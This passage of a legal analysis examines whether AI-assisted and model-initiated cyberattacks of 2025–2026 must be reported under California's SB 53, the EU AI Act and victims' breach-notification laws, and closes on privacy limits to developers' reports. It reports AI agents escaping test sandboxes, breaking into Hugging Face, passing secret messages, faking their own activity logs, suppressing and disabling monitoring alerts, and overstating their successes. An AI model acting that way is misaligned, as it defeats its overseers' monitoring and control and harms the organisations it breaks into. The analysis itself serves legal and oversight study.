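Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from scouting a network to attacking it, or to decide which data to take. These are among the most important decisions in an intrusion, so it would be hard to argue that Claude worked with "no meaningful human oversight", which is a condition of California's cyberattack clause.

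The clause depends on whether meaningful oversight existed, not on how much of the work the model did. A prosecutor could still argue that someone who approves a handful of steps out of thousands is not really supervising the rest. But the attackers had a practical reason to check Claude's work, because it sometimes reported obtaining login details that did not work.

Even if the group had let Claude work without any human supervision, the campaign would probably have fallen outside California's definition, which also requires a certain amount of harm. Anthropic reported no deaths, and a victim of espionage may never be able to put a dollar figure on its losses.

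The EU definition leads to a different result because the human approvals don't matter. According to Anthropic, Claude collected usernames and passwords and extracted large amounts of private data. Login details are usually personal data because they relate to identifiable people, so the theft probably infringed obligations that protect a fundamental right. But Anthropic did not name the victims, and it is unclear whether any were in the EU. The duty would also have depended on whether the group used a model released before or after 2 August 2025.

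### Extortion of 17 organizations

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and gave authorities technical details of the attack.

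This criminal delegated more than the spies did. For instance, Claude chose which files to steal and analyzed victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. The case comes closer to an unsupervised attack, although a person still ran the campaign.

The sums were far below California's $1 billion threshold. If all 17 victims had paid $1 million each and a court had counted the thefts as one incident, the total would have been $17 million, or 1.7 percent of the threshold.

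Records from hospitals and government bodies almost always contain personal data, so the thefts probably fit the EU definition if they affected people in the EU. But the EU duty had applied for less than a month when Anthropic published its report, and it probably did not yet cover the models the criminal had used.

### Stolen card records in 2026

The most serious misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report is probably the theft of millions of payment card records from a technology provider. California's law was probably in force at the time, because the report covers only one month before 2026.

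A group of people carried out this theft with Claude's help, and their involvement probably takes it outside the cyberattack clause. Even if an agent had stolen five million card records on its own, the losses would have had to average more than $200 a card to exceed $1 billion. That seems unlikely, because card issuers can cancel stolen cards.

The group's claim that it could control car chargers would not change the result, because neither definition covers an unused ability to cause harm.

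In the EU, the theft of the card records would probably have to be reported, because they are personal data about a very large number of people. This assumes that some of those people were in the EU and that the model was one with systemic risk. Under the code of practice, Anthropic's first report would be due within 15 days, or within five if the theft also counts as a serious cybersecurity breach.

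### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was model-initiated, carried out by agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents were using inside OpenAI's systems, and about 700 joined the attack. These counts come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and investigated the attack with OpenAI's permission.

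According to the California Attorney General's complaint, the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. The agents reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), but Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

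Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it without help and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. By then someone had also alerted the FBI, according to a Reuters report cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI made its own role public on 21 July.

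OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, and the complaint alleges that it ignored or missed evidence that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. But OpenAI could not have learned of the July attack from an unexplained anomaly in May. It had discovered that attack by 21 July at the latest, so if the attack was reportable, the report to Cal OES was due by 5 August. The New York and Illinois laws would have required a report by 24 July, had they been in force.

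### Why most of the state definition does not fit

No attacker was supervising the agents, so the attack meets the requirement that excludes most misuse, but it does not meet the harm requirement. In a July article for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena concluded that three of the four entries did not apply because each requires actual injury or catastrophic damage. The attack caused no known physical injury and only limited financial loss.

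Even the entry on loss of control applies only when someone is injured. According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, because it also counted loss of control that caused financial damage. Stopping an intrusion, investigating it and repairing the damage costs a company money, and that version set no minimum amount.

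### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The remaining entry covers a model that deceives its developer. One element is that the model must use deceptive techniques against the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably met this element, since the agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the agents might simply have used every means available to complete the task, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

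Evidence of deception has since grown. METR's investigation, published in late August, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Developers use logs to monitor models, so falsifying them looks like deception on almost any definition. A lawyer for OpenAI could still argue that the agents faked the entries to earn a better score, not to evade monitoring. The act does not define deception or specify whether a model's purpose matters.

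The deception must also happen "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably met this element too, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The exclusion appears only in the deception entry and covers only tests meant to bring out that deceptive behavior, so KQED is too broad in describing the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

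A test of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 comes closer to what the exclusion describes. A researcher challenged the model to break out of an isolated system and send a message, and it did both. But Mythos then went beyond the request by building a route to the wider internet, so the exclusion might not cover everything it did.

Finally, the deception must occur in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest element to satisfy. They wrote that better autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but that most improvements in AI do too. They also thought an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries fell far short of the mass casualties or enormous losses that the law describes.

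That argument gives a lot of weight to the damage, which this entry does not require. The word "demonstrates" suggests that an incident matters for what it reveals about future danger. Hundreds of agents broke into a company together while their developer failed to notice, and the same abilities could do far more harm if the target were a hospital network. On the other hand, the agents were looking for test answers. Their hacking skill alone isn't enough either, because the entry concerns what the manner of the deception demonstrates. The faked logs might meet that requirement if they helped the attack go unnoticed.

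Whether OpenAI had to report is therefore uncertain, though the case for a duty is stronger now than it was in July. Arnold and Llerena argue that basic reports should not depend on questions like these. Officials often need more information to tell whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous, and a report is supposed to provide it.

Even a mandatory report might not have answered many questions. Arnold and Llerena listed some that the public needed answered, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before. California's form requires little more than a date, a reason and a short description. METR's voluntary investigation covered far more, but OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards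 and response had worked.

### What Cal OES decided

On 10 August 2026, the Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not intended to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

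Neither remark makes clear which element was missing. Snow testified more than two weeks before OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, and before METR published its findings about the logs. Cal OES may therefore have judged the deception entry without the best evidence for it.

The agency's view does not bind a court, and the Attorney General is the official who can sue for a penalty. But a company facing similar facts can cite the statement to show that it acted reasonably in not reporting, and a judge might give some weight to the interpretation of the agency that receives the reports.

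Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies about the attack. Those communications do not replace a report to Cal OES, but they mean that the government knew about the attack even though state law did not require OpenAI to report it.

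### Would the EU have required a report?

OpenAI's best argument against an EU duty to report is that the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. But Arnold and Llerena identify two models that took part in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model, and describe only the second as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU, the exemption would not cover its part in the attack.

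The attack would then have to fit one of the act's four outcomes. It killed nobody and is not known to have disrupted critical infrastructure. Hugging Face had to spend money on its response, but that may not count as serious harm to property. The answer depends mostly on what the five datasets contained. If they included personal data, the intrusion probably infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights, even though the agents were only looking for test answers. OpenAI would have a much better case for not reporting if the datasets held only technical material.

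If the attack qualified and OpenAI learned of its models' role on 21 July, the code's five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach would have expired on 26 July. The Commission gained the power to fine developers a week later.

### Other model-initiated attacks

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but had not tried to conceal what they did. If that is right, the deception entry does not apply. The other entries do not apply either, because the incidents caused no reported injury or catastrophic loss.

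The hijacking of the German website fits the deception entry slightly better, because OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages outside the company's systems, which could count as a deceptive technique if they did so to avoid monitoring. But taking over a dormant website is weak evidence that a model could cause mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover this incident or the attacks by Anthropic's and Meta's models.

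Other alleged incidents appear in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which several nonprofits filed against five AI companies on 12 November. Citing press reports, the nonprofits allege that AI agents gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

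The Australian incident could test whether the EU definition covers harm outside the Union. The police report shows how much the duty to report under California law can depend on chance. If officers had acted on the false information and injured someone, the developer might have had to report a loss of control.

### What California's lawsuit is about

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into OpenAI in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Its title page and introduction do not mention SB 53 or allege that OpenAI failed to file a report with Cal OES. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a forum post that lists the claims, does not include a violation of SB 53 either.

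The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI acted unfairly by developing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it deceived the public about how safely it tested them. According to Vinyas, the deception claim also covers the agents' conduct, including their use of stolen or falsified credentials to enter other organizations' systems.

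A public nuisance interferes with rights that a whole community or a large number of people share. The state argues that the break-ins obstructed the free use of property and that OpenAI's practices endanger anyone in California with an internet-connected device. This theory doesn't require 50 deaths, a billion dollars of damage or a reportable incident.

Bonta's choice of laws makes sense if the state wants to change how OpenAI tests its models. To win a claim for failure to report, the state would have had to overcome Snow's testimony, and the penalty would have been at most $1 million per violation. Under the laws he chose, a court can order the company to stop the practices, repay money and give up profits.

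The civil penalties could be smaller or much larger than under SB 53, depending on how the court counts violations. The maximum is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the maximum total would be $400,000. If it counted each customer who saw a misleading statement about safety as a violation, the total could far exceed $1 million.

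OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. The Attorney General's office learned the larger number through its own investigation. It still lacks the details of many incidents because, it says, OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Bonta calls the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

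OpenAI disputes that it was secretive. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations and created a framework for disclosing further cases. It also said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

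One episode Bonta cites may fit SB 53's deception entry better than the Hugging Face attack does. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If this happened during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to show that the episode demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk and that the agents used deception, since a model can switch off a monitor openly.

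### The cases compared

The table applies the definitions as if every law had been in force and had covered the models involved.

| Case | State definition | EU definition |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | No: people approved the main steps | Probably: the spies took login details, which are usually personal data |
| Extortion of 17 organizations, 2025 | No: losses were far below $1 billion | Probably: hospital and government records contain personal data |
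| Theft of card records, 2026 | Probably not: people carried out the theft with the model's help | Probably: the records were personal data |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Uncertain: the deception may not have shown materially increased catastrophic risk | Uncertain: it depends on whether the five datasets held personal data |
| Anthropic's four test incidents, 2026 | No: no reported injury and no concealment | Uncertain: it depends on what the models accessed or damaged |
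| Hijacked German website, 2026 | Probably not: little sign of catastrophic risk | Doubtful: nobody has shown measurable harm |

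## How do the developer's duties fit with the victim's?

One attack can lead to two sets of reports. The developer reports on its model, if the attack meets one of the definitions in the AI laws, and the victim reports on the intrusion into its own systems. Victims' duties are older and much easier to trigger. The theft of a few thousand customers' records falls far short of a critical safety incident under California's law, but the company that lost them will almost certainly have to tell someone. The reports usually go to different offices, and filing one does not remove the duty to file the other.

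### What a victim may have to report

Several laws can apply to the same victim.

| Law | What starts the clock | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US critical infrastructure, not yet in force) | Reasonable belief that a qualifying incident occurred, or payment of a ransom | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom |
| HIPAA (US health care) | Discovery of a breach of health information | Patients and the federal health department | 60 days at most, if 500 or more people are affected |
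| State breach laws | Usually discovery of a breach of personal data | Affected residents, often the state attorney general | Varies: 30 days for residents in California and New York |
| SEC rule of 2023 (US public companies) | The company's decision that an incident is material to investors | The public | 4 business days |
| NIS2 (EU essential services) | Awareness of a significant incident | National cyber response team or regulator | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a final report a month later |
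| GDPR Article 33 | Awareness of a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours |
| GDPR Article 34 | A breach likely to put people at high risk | The people affected | Without undue delay |

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will impose the broadest federal reporting duty once its final rule takes effect. Mascellino (2026) reported on 10 November, in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, that the rule had been under White House review since 1 October. CISA had missed a statutory deadline of October 2025. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA.

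Congress set the deadlines in CIRCIA but left CISA to decide which organizations must meet them. That question was still open in October, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). CISA's 2024 proposal would have covered hospitals with at least 100 beds, as well as small rural hospitals with "critical access" status.

Victims already complain that their reporting duties overlap. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how a utility can owe reports on one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

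NIS2 treats near misses differently from the AI laws. Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it has caused severe disruption or loss or "is capable of causing" it. A power company that stops an intruder just before a blackout may therefore have to report the incident, while the developer of the model the intruder used probably does not.

### Must the developer tell the victim?

The frontier AI laws do not require the developer to tell the victim. Even California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life, in the text that AGORA reproduces, requires disclosure only to "an authority". If an agent is shutting down a hospital's equipment, the developer satisfies the rule by calling the police, even if the police never contact the hospital, but not by calling only the hospital. New York and Illinois have the same rule.

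The EU AI Act requires developers to report possible corrective measures to the AI Office. Warning the victim would be an obvious measure, but the act does not require it. Signatories of the code of practice must describe their response in the first report, so the AI Office could at least see whether the developer had warned anyone.

Developers do warn victims voluntarily, as Anthropic did during the 2025 espionage campaign, but victims can be hard to identify and convince. The logs may contain only an IP address, which can belong to a hosting company that serves thousands of businesses. Once the developer has identified the victim, it still has to reach someone who will believe the warning. An unexpected email about a break-in, with a file attached, looks much like the phishing emails that employees learn to delete.

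A government agency can vouch for a developer's warning. CISA accepts voluntary reports from any organization and uses them to identify campaigns and "warn potential targets", CISA official Chris Butera said in a statement quoted by Mascellino. In the EU, Article 30 of NIS2 lets organizations outside the directive's scope voluntarily notify national response teams of incidents, threats and near misses. A developer could use that route to reach an energy company it has no contact with.

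Infrastructure operators want Congress to protect this kind of exchange. *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that in November 2026 their associations cited AI threats when urging lawmakers to renew the law for another ten years.

### Can a warning start the victim's clock?

A developer's warning can start the victim's reporting period if it is specific and credible enough. How certain the victim must be depends on which law applies.

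Under the GDPR, a company becomes aware of a breach when it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, allows a short investigation after an outside tip, and the 72-hour reporting period does not run during that investigation. But if the tip includes clear evidence, such as a copy of the leaked records, the company counts as aware at once.

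A 2024 EU regulation takes the same approach to NIS2 and expressly mentions tips from third parties. It covers cloud companies and certain other digital businesses. It doesn't cover energy firms, but a national regulator would probably reason the same way about them.

The American tests vary more:

- **CIRCIA** will require only a reasonable belief, so a detailed warning could be enough before the victim has finished checking it.
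- **HIPAA** treats a hospital as having discovered a breach on the day it would have known of it by using reasonable diligence. A hospital that leaves a credible warning unread for three weeks may find that the 60 days have been running all along.
- **California's breach law** counts 30 days from "discovery or notification" of the breach. A warning that describes a confirmed theft could arguably start that period by itself.
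- **The SEC rule** counts from the company's own decision that the incident is material. A warning does not start the four days, but the company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident.

A message that an organization "may have been targeted" probably doesn't start any of these periods, although it should prompt a search. If the developer supplies the times of the intrusion, the employee login the attacker used and the names of the copied files, the victim can compare them with its own records within hours.

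The developer also needs to distinguish data returned by the victim's computers from the model's account of the attack. In the 2025 campaign, Claude's output sometimes included false reports of success, so a warning based on the model's summary could describe a break-in that never happened. A directory listing from the hospital's patient database is much better evidence, though the attacker could have been inside a decoy or a practice network.

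### Does one report replace the other?

SB 53's duties add to those under other laws and do not replace them. A developer that has reported to Cal OES must still send any breach notices it owes, and the victim's duties remain the same. A victim's report also does not excuse a developer from reporting under New York or Illinois law.

CIRCIA's exception for duplicate reports would not cover a developer's report to a state. The exception lets an organization skip its report to CISA if the organization itself must give substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar time and CISA has an agreement with that agency.

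CIRCIA also lets a third party file on a victim's behalf. A hospital could ask the developer to file, just as it might ask its lawyers, but the hospital would remain responsible for filing on time.

CIRCIA is also unlikely to qualify as a federal standard that California could accept in place of its own reporting rules. CIRCIA's deadline is shorter than California's, but Congress wrote the law for attacks on infrastructure operators' own systems, so it would not require a developer to report what a customer did with its model elsewhere.

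If a developer and a victim report the same attack to different agencies, anyone who adds up the agencies' totals may count it twice. The AI laws do not require the two reports to share a reference number, and Cal OES can send a developer's report to the federal government but does not have to. An official who sees both reports can match them if they include the same IP addresses and times.

### What each side knows

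The developer can usually describe the attacker's work with the model, while the victim can describe the damage.

| | Developer | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Prompts, failed attempts and changes of plan | Usually nothing |
| Attacker | Account, payment and connection records, which may be false or stolen | IP addresses and tools left on its network |
| Other targets | Those the same account attacked with the model | Usually none |
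| Intrusion | Commands that passed through the model | Its own logs, including steps taken without the model |
| Role of AI | Which model, and how closely a person appeared to direct it | Often unknown |
| Loss | Estimates and the attacker's claims | Data taken, repair costs, downtime and injuries |

A victim could accurately complete CISA's new reporting form, introduced in November 2026, without mentioning AI. According to Mascellino, victims must indicate whether the incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. They then describe what they saw using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' behavior. An AI agent that guesses a password and copies a database fits these categories just as a human hacker does.

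CISA hopes that the more detailed answers will help it connect attacks that would otherwise look unrelated. A developer may already know of the connection. If someone used one account to attack 12 companies, the developer's records could link all 12 attacks, even if the attacker used a different method each time. But officials would need the victims' reports to learn which companies lost data, or whether the attacker returned later with ordinary hacking tools.

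### When the developer has its own duty to notify

A developer can have the same reporting duties as any other victim when someone breaks into its systems. If intruders take customers' conversations, state breach laws and the GDPR may apply.

The theft of model weights usually involves no personal data, so data breach notification laws usually would not require the developer to report it, but CIRCIA might. CISA's 2024 proposed rule under CIRCIA covered most larger companies in the critical infrastructure sectors, which include information technology. Under a similar final rule, a large developer would probably have to report the theft within 72 hours, even though SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury.

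In the EU, NIS2 might already require a developer to report the theft of its model weights. A developer that sells access to its models over the internet could count as a cloud computing provider, and the 2024 implementing regulation treats the theft of such a provider's trade secrets as a significant incident. This duty would not depend on whether stolen weights fit the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which is uncertain.

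A developer can also be a data processor, a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf. A European clinic that uses a model to summarize patients' records is normally the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. If the developer suffers a breach of those records, Article 33(2) of the GDPR requires it to tell the clinic without undue delay, however small the risk. The clinic then decides whether to notify the authority and the patients. HIPAA similarly requires a contractor that handles health records to tell the hospital within 60 days.

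These duties depend on whose data the intruder reached. If a thief steals a clinic's API key and uses it only to attack other companies at the clinic's expense, the clinic may not have suffered a personal data breach. If the key also gives the thief access to the clinic's stored conversations, the clinic probably has suffered one.

A developer may have promised its customers by contract to report security problems. NIS2 requires energy companies and other covered organizations to manage the risks from their suppliers, which gives them a reason to demand such a promise. The promise could matter when an intruder takes over an AI agent that the customer itself uses.

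Most victims of misuse have no contract with the developer. The developer may still hold copies of their data, because an attacker's agent often sends stolen files to the model for sorting. California's breach law requires a business that "maintains" personal data it does not own to tell the owner immediately after discovering a breach. A hospital could argue that this duty covers its stolen patient records in the developer's logs. The argument is weak, because the breach happened on the hospital's computers before the copies reached the developer.

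### When the developer's own agents are the attacker

In a model-initiated attack, the developer has no customer to identify and should have a full record of what its agents did. But a warning to the victim is also an admission to a company that may sue. The developer's lawyers may want to limit what it shares, and the victim's lawyers may be reluctant to discuss security failings that could weaken its claim.

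The victim's duties do not depend on the intruder's motive. Agents looking for test answers can cause a personal data breach as easily as thieves can. But the European Data Protection Board lets a breached company consider whether the data went to a recipient it can trust to return or delete it. If the developer can show that it isolated and deleted everything its agents took, the victim may not need to notify the people affected.

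To use that argument, the victim would have to rely on the developer whose agents broke in. The developer has an interest in downplaying the incident, and if it lost control of its agents, it may not know where they sent the data. OpenAI's agents, for example, exchanged messages on an outside website for two months. An independent review of the logs would be better evidence than the developer's assurance.

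The victim may also be the one who warns the developer. OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control of its agents. A developer in that position has no early knowledge to share, so a duty to warn victims would achieve little.

### One account, two victims

In March 2027, a developer finds that someone has used one account to attack a US hospital and a Dutch energy firm. A person approved each main step, and nobody was hurt. The hospital belongs to a company listed on a stock exchange. In this example, CIRCIA is in force and covers the hospital, NIS2 covers the energy firm, and the developer has signed the EU code. All times are in one time zone.

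- **Day 0, Monday, 9:00.** An analyst sees that the account's agent copied patient records from the hospital and entered the energy firm's network. The logs do not show what it took there. The developer bans the account. No state AI law requires a report.
- **Day 0, 15:00.** The developer sends each victim the times of the intrusion, the logins used and the attacker's IP addresses. No AI law requires this either.
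- **Day 1, Tuesday, 10:00.** Both victims confirm the intrusions. The hospital has lost 40,000 patients' records. The energy firm has lost customer records, and its billing system is down. The CIRCIA, HIPAA, NIS2 and GDPR periods begin.
- **Day 2, Wednesday, 10:00.** The energy firm's early warning under NIS2 is due.
- **Day 3, Thursday.** The energy firm tells the developer about the stolen customer records. The developer's reporting period under the EU code begins.
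- **Day 4, Friday, 10:00.** The hospital's report to CISA is due. So are the energy firm's fuller NIS2 notice and its GDPR report. Later that day, the hospital's parent company decides that the theft is material to investors.
- **Day 8, Tuesday.** The developer's first report to the AI Office is due, if the code's five-day deadline covers attacks on third parties. Otherwise, it has until day 18.
- **Day 10, Thursday.** The parent company must disclose the theft publicly under the SEC rule.
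- **Day 35.** The energy firm's final NIS2 report is due, if it filed the fuller notice on day 4.
- **Day 61.** The hospital must have notified its patients and the federal health department. State law may set an earlier date.

If the warning alone counted as discovery under HIPAA, the last deadline would fall on day 60 instead. The developer's EU deadline could be three days earlier if the theft of American patients' records counts as a serious incident, because the developer knew about the theft on day 0.

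At least six authorities receive a report: CISA, the health department, the SEC, a Dutch cyber authority, the Dutch data protection authority and the AI Office. Only the AI Office receives its report from the developer. American authorities may not learn that the person who robbed the hospital also broke into a European energy network unless the developer volunteers the information or European officials pass it on.

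The victims' deadlines also depend on a warning that the developer was not required to send. If the developer had banned the account and said nothing, the hospital and the energy firm might not have noticed for months. Most of their reporting periods would have started only when they did, and the patients would have learned of the theft even later.

### When the police ask for delay

Police sometimes want a victim to keep an attack quiet so that the suspect does not destroy evidence. In the example, the FBI might ask the hospital on day 6 to wait 30 days before telling anyone.

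HIPAA lets the hospital delay notice if an official states in writing that notice would impede a criminal investigation and specifies how long to wait. After an oral request, the hospital can wait up to 30 days. The hold would end on day 36, well before the hospital's HIPAA deadline. Many state breach laws have similar exceptions.

The SEC rule is stricter because only the US Attorney General can authorize a delay, after finding that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. An FBI agent's request would not change the day 10 deadline, so the public filing could alert the attacker while the hospital was still holding back letters to its patients.

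By the time of the request, the energy firm would have filed all the reports it owed the authorities except the final NIS2 one. Neither law has a general police exception for reports to authorities, but a company can delay telling the people affected if early disclosure would hamper an investigation.

The AI laws have no express exception for police investigations either. A developer that needed more time could try to invoke the EU code's allowance for "exceptional circumstances", but its report to the AI Office is confidential and should rarely interfere with an investigation. The same is true of reports to the states.

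A request on day 0 would be more troubling. To watch the attacker, the police might ask the developer to leave the account open and not warn the victims. The developer could refuse, since an informal request is not a court order. But no AI law requires a warning, so it could also agree. The hospital would then keep losing records without knowing it had anything to report.

### The EU's plan for a single entry point

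In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single portal for incident reports. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run it and pass each report to the right authorities. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarizes the principle as "report once, share many". The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a bill that is not yet law and is separate from the AI amendments that took effect in July 2026.

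The portal would change where companies file more than it would change their reporting duties. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that NIS2's triggers, deadlines and required contents would stay the same. The only deadline the Commission proposed to change is the GDPR's, from 72 to 96 hours, according to Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single entry point for cyber incident reporting*. In the example, the energy firm's GDPR report and NIS2 notice are now both due on day 4. The GDPR report would instead be due on day 5, but the firm could still submit both together on day 4.

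The developer's report would remain separate from the victim's. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists six laws that the portal would serve, including NIS2 and the GDPR but not the AI Act. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked lawmakers to add the AI Act. That would put both reports in one system, though officials would still need permission and a reason to compare them.

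Many governments oppose an EU-level portal. They argue that it would be complex and could endanger national security, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. A single store of reports about unrepaired weaknesses would attract spies. Cyprus, then chairing the talks among governments, proposed a compromise under which ENISA would set up an information point on incident reporting. Agence Europe also reports that more than a dozen member states, including France, Germany and Spain, supported the compromise.

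On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, adopted a position that replaces the single portal with an entry point in each country. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council also wants more uniform rules for notifications, including those that cross borders. Final negotiations cannot begin until Parliament agrees on its own position. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, published on 7 December, reports that Parliament's talks have paused because its largest group, the center-right EPP, is divided. Under the Commission's plan, ENISA would have 18 months after the law enters into force to build the portal.

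Common reporting forms may arrive sooner. The EU agreed on templates for NIS2 incident reports in May 2026, and the Commission plans to make them mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *EU adopts unified cyber incident reporting templates under NIS2*.

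## Does privacy law allow a developer to report its users?

Privacy law usually lets a developer report an attack, but it limits what the report can reveal about the user. In the United States, the main limit comes from a 1986 law on communications companies, and courts have not settled whether it covers AI services. In the EU, the GDPR requires a legal basis for disclosing anything that could identify a person. A developer can meet California's reporting duty without naming anyone. Reports under the EU code of practice are meant to include much more detail, so they are harder to reconcile with privacy law.

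### Does the Stored Communications Act cover AI services?

The Stored Communications Act (SCA) limits what two kinds of company that serve the public may disclose about their customers. An electronic communication service lets people send or receive messages, such as email. A remote computing service stores or processes data for customers. Section 2702 (reproduced by FindLaw) bars both from knowingly disclosing the contents of customers' communications to anyone unless an exception applies. They also need an exception to give a government body other customer records, such as names, payment details and IP addresses, but they may give those records to anyone else without one.

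If the SCA covers AI developers, a developer may freely tell a hospital the attacker's IP address but needs an exception to tell Cal OES. It also needs an exception to show either of them the attacker's prompts.

*Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that the SCA does cover these companies. Courts have long treated the data a browser sends to a website as electronic communications, and they have treated search queries as the contents of communications. On this view, prompts and a model's responses are contents too. Federal agents may agree, since they cited the SCA when applying for a warrant to search OpenAI's records, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent who wrote the application may have reused a template.

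Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, also count prompts as contents, even though no other person receives them. The statute protects material "created by means of computer processing" of what a customer sends, which describes a model's output well.

In a 2024 decision in a murder case, however, the California Court of Appeal held that Snap and Meta fall outside the SCA's limits because they access and use customers' data for their own business purposes. The statute protects data held by a remote computing service only if the service holds it "solely" to provide storage or processing and may not access the contents for other services. A developer that trains its models on consumers' conversations resembles Snap, but it looks more like a storage company when it promises a business customer not to train on that customer's data. The same developer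 could therefore be free to disclose a criminal's chats from a consumer subscription but not requests the same criminal made through a business account.

The digital rights group EFF urged the California Supreme Court to overrule the decision, arguing that people expect privacy even from providers that can access their messages.

Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) found no reported decision that directly addresses whether a conversation with a chatbot is a protected communication. Two court orders from 2026 leave the question open. In June, a New York court quashed subpoenas to an AI provider for a litigant's prompts, but it did so because the prompts were protected preparation for a lawsuit, according to the National Law Review. In January, a federal court upheld orders requiring OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs to its opponents in copyright litigation,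 according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). That order is hard to reconcile with the view that the Stored Communications Act (SCA) protects prompts, because the SCA has no exception for civil lawsuits.

A cautious developer will assume that the SCA applies. A user who wins a claim under it can recover at least $1,000, and one careless report could disclose many users' conversations.

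### The exceptions that a developer could use

| Exception | Contents | Other records | When it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
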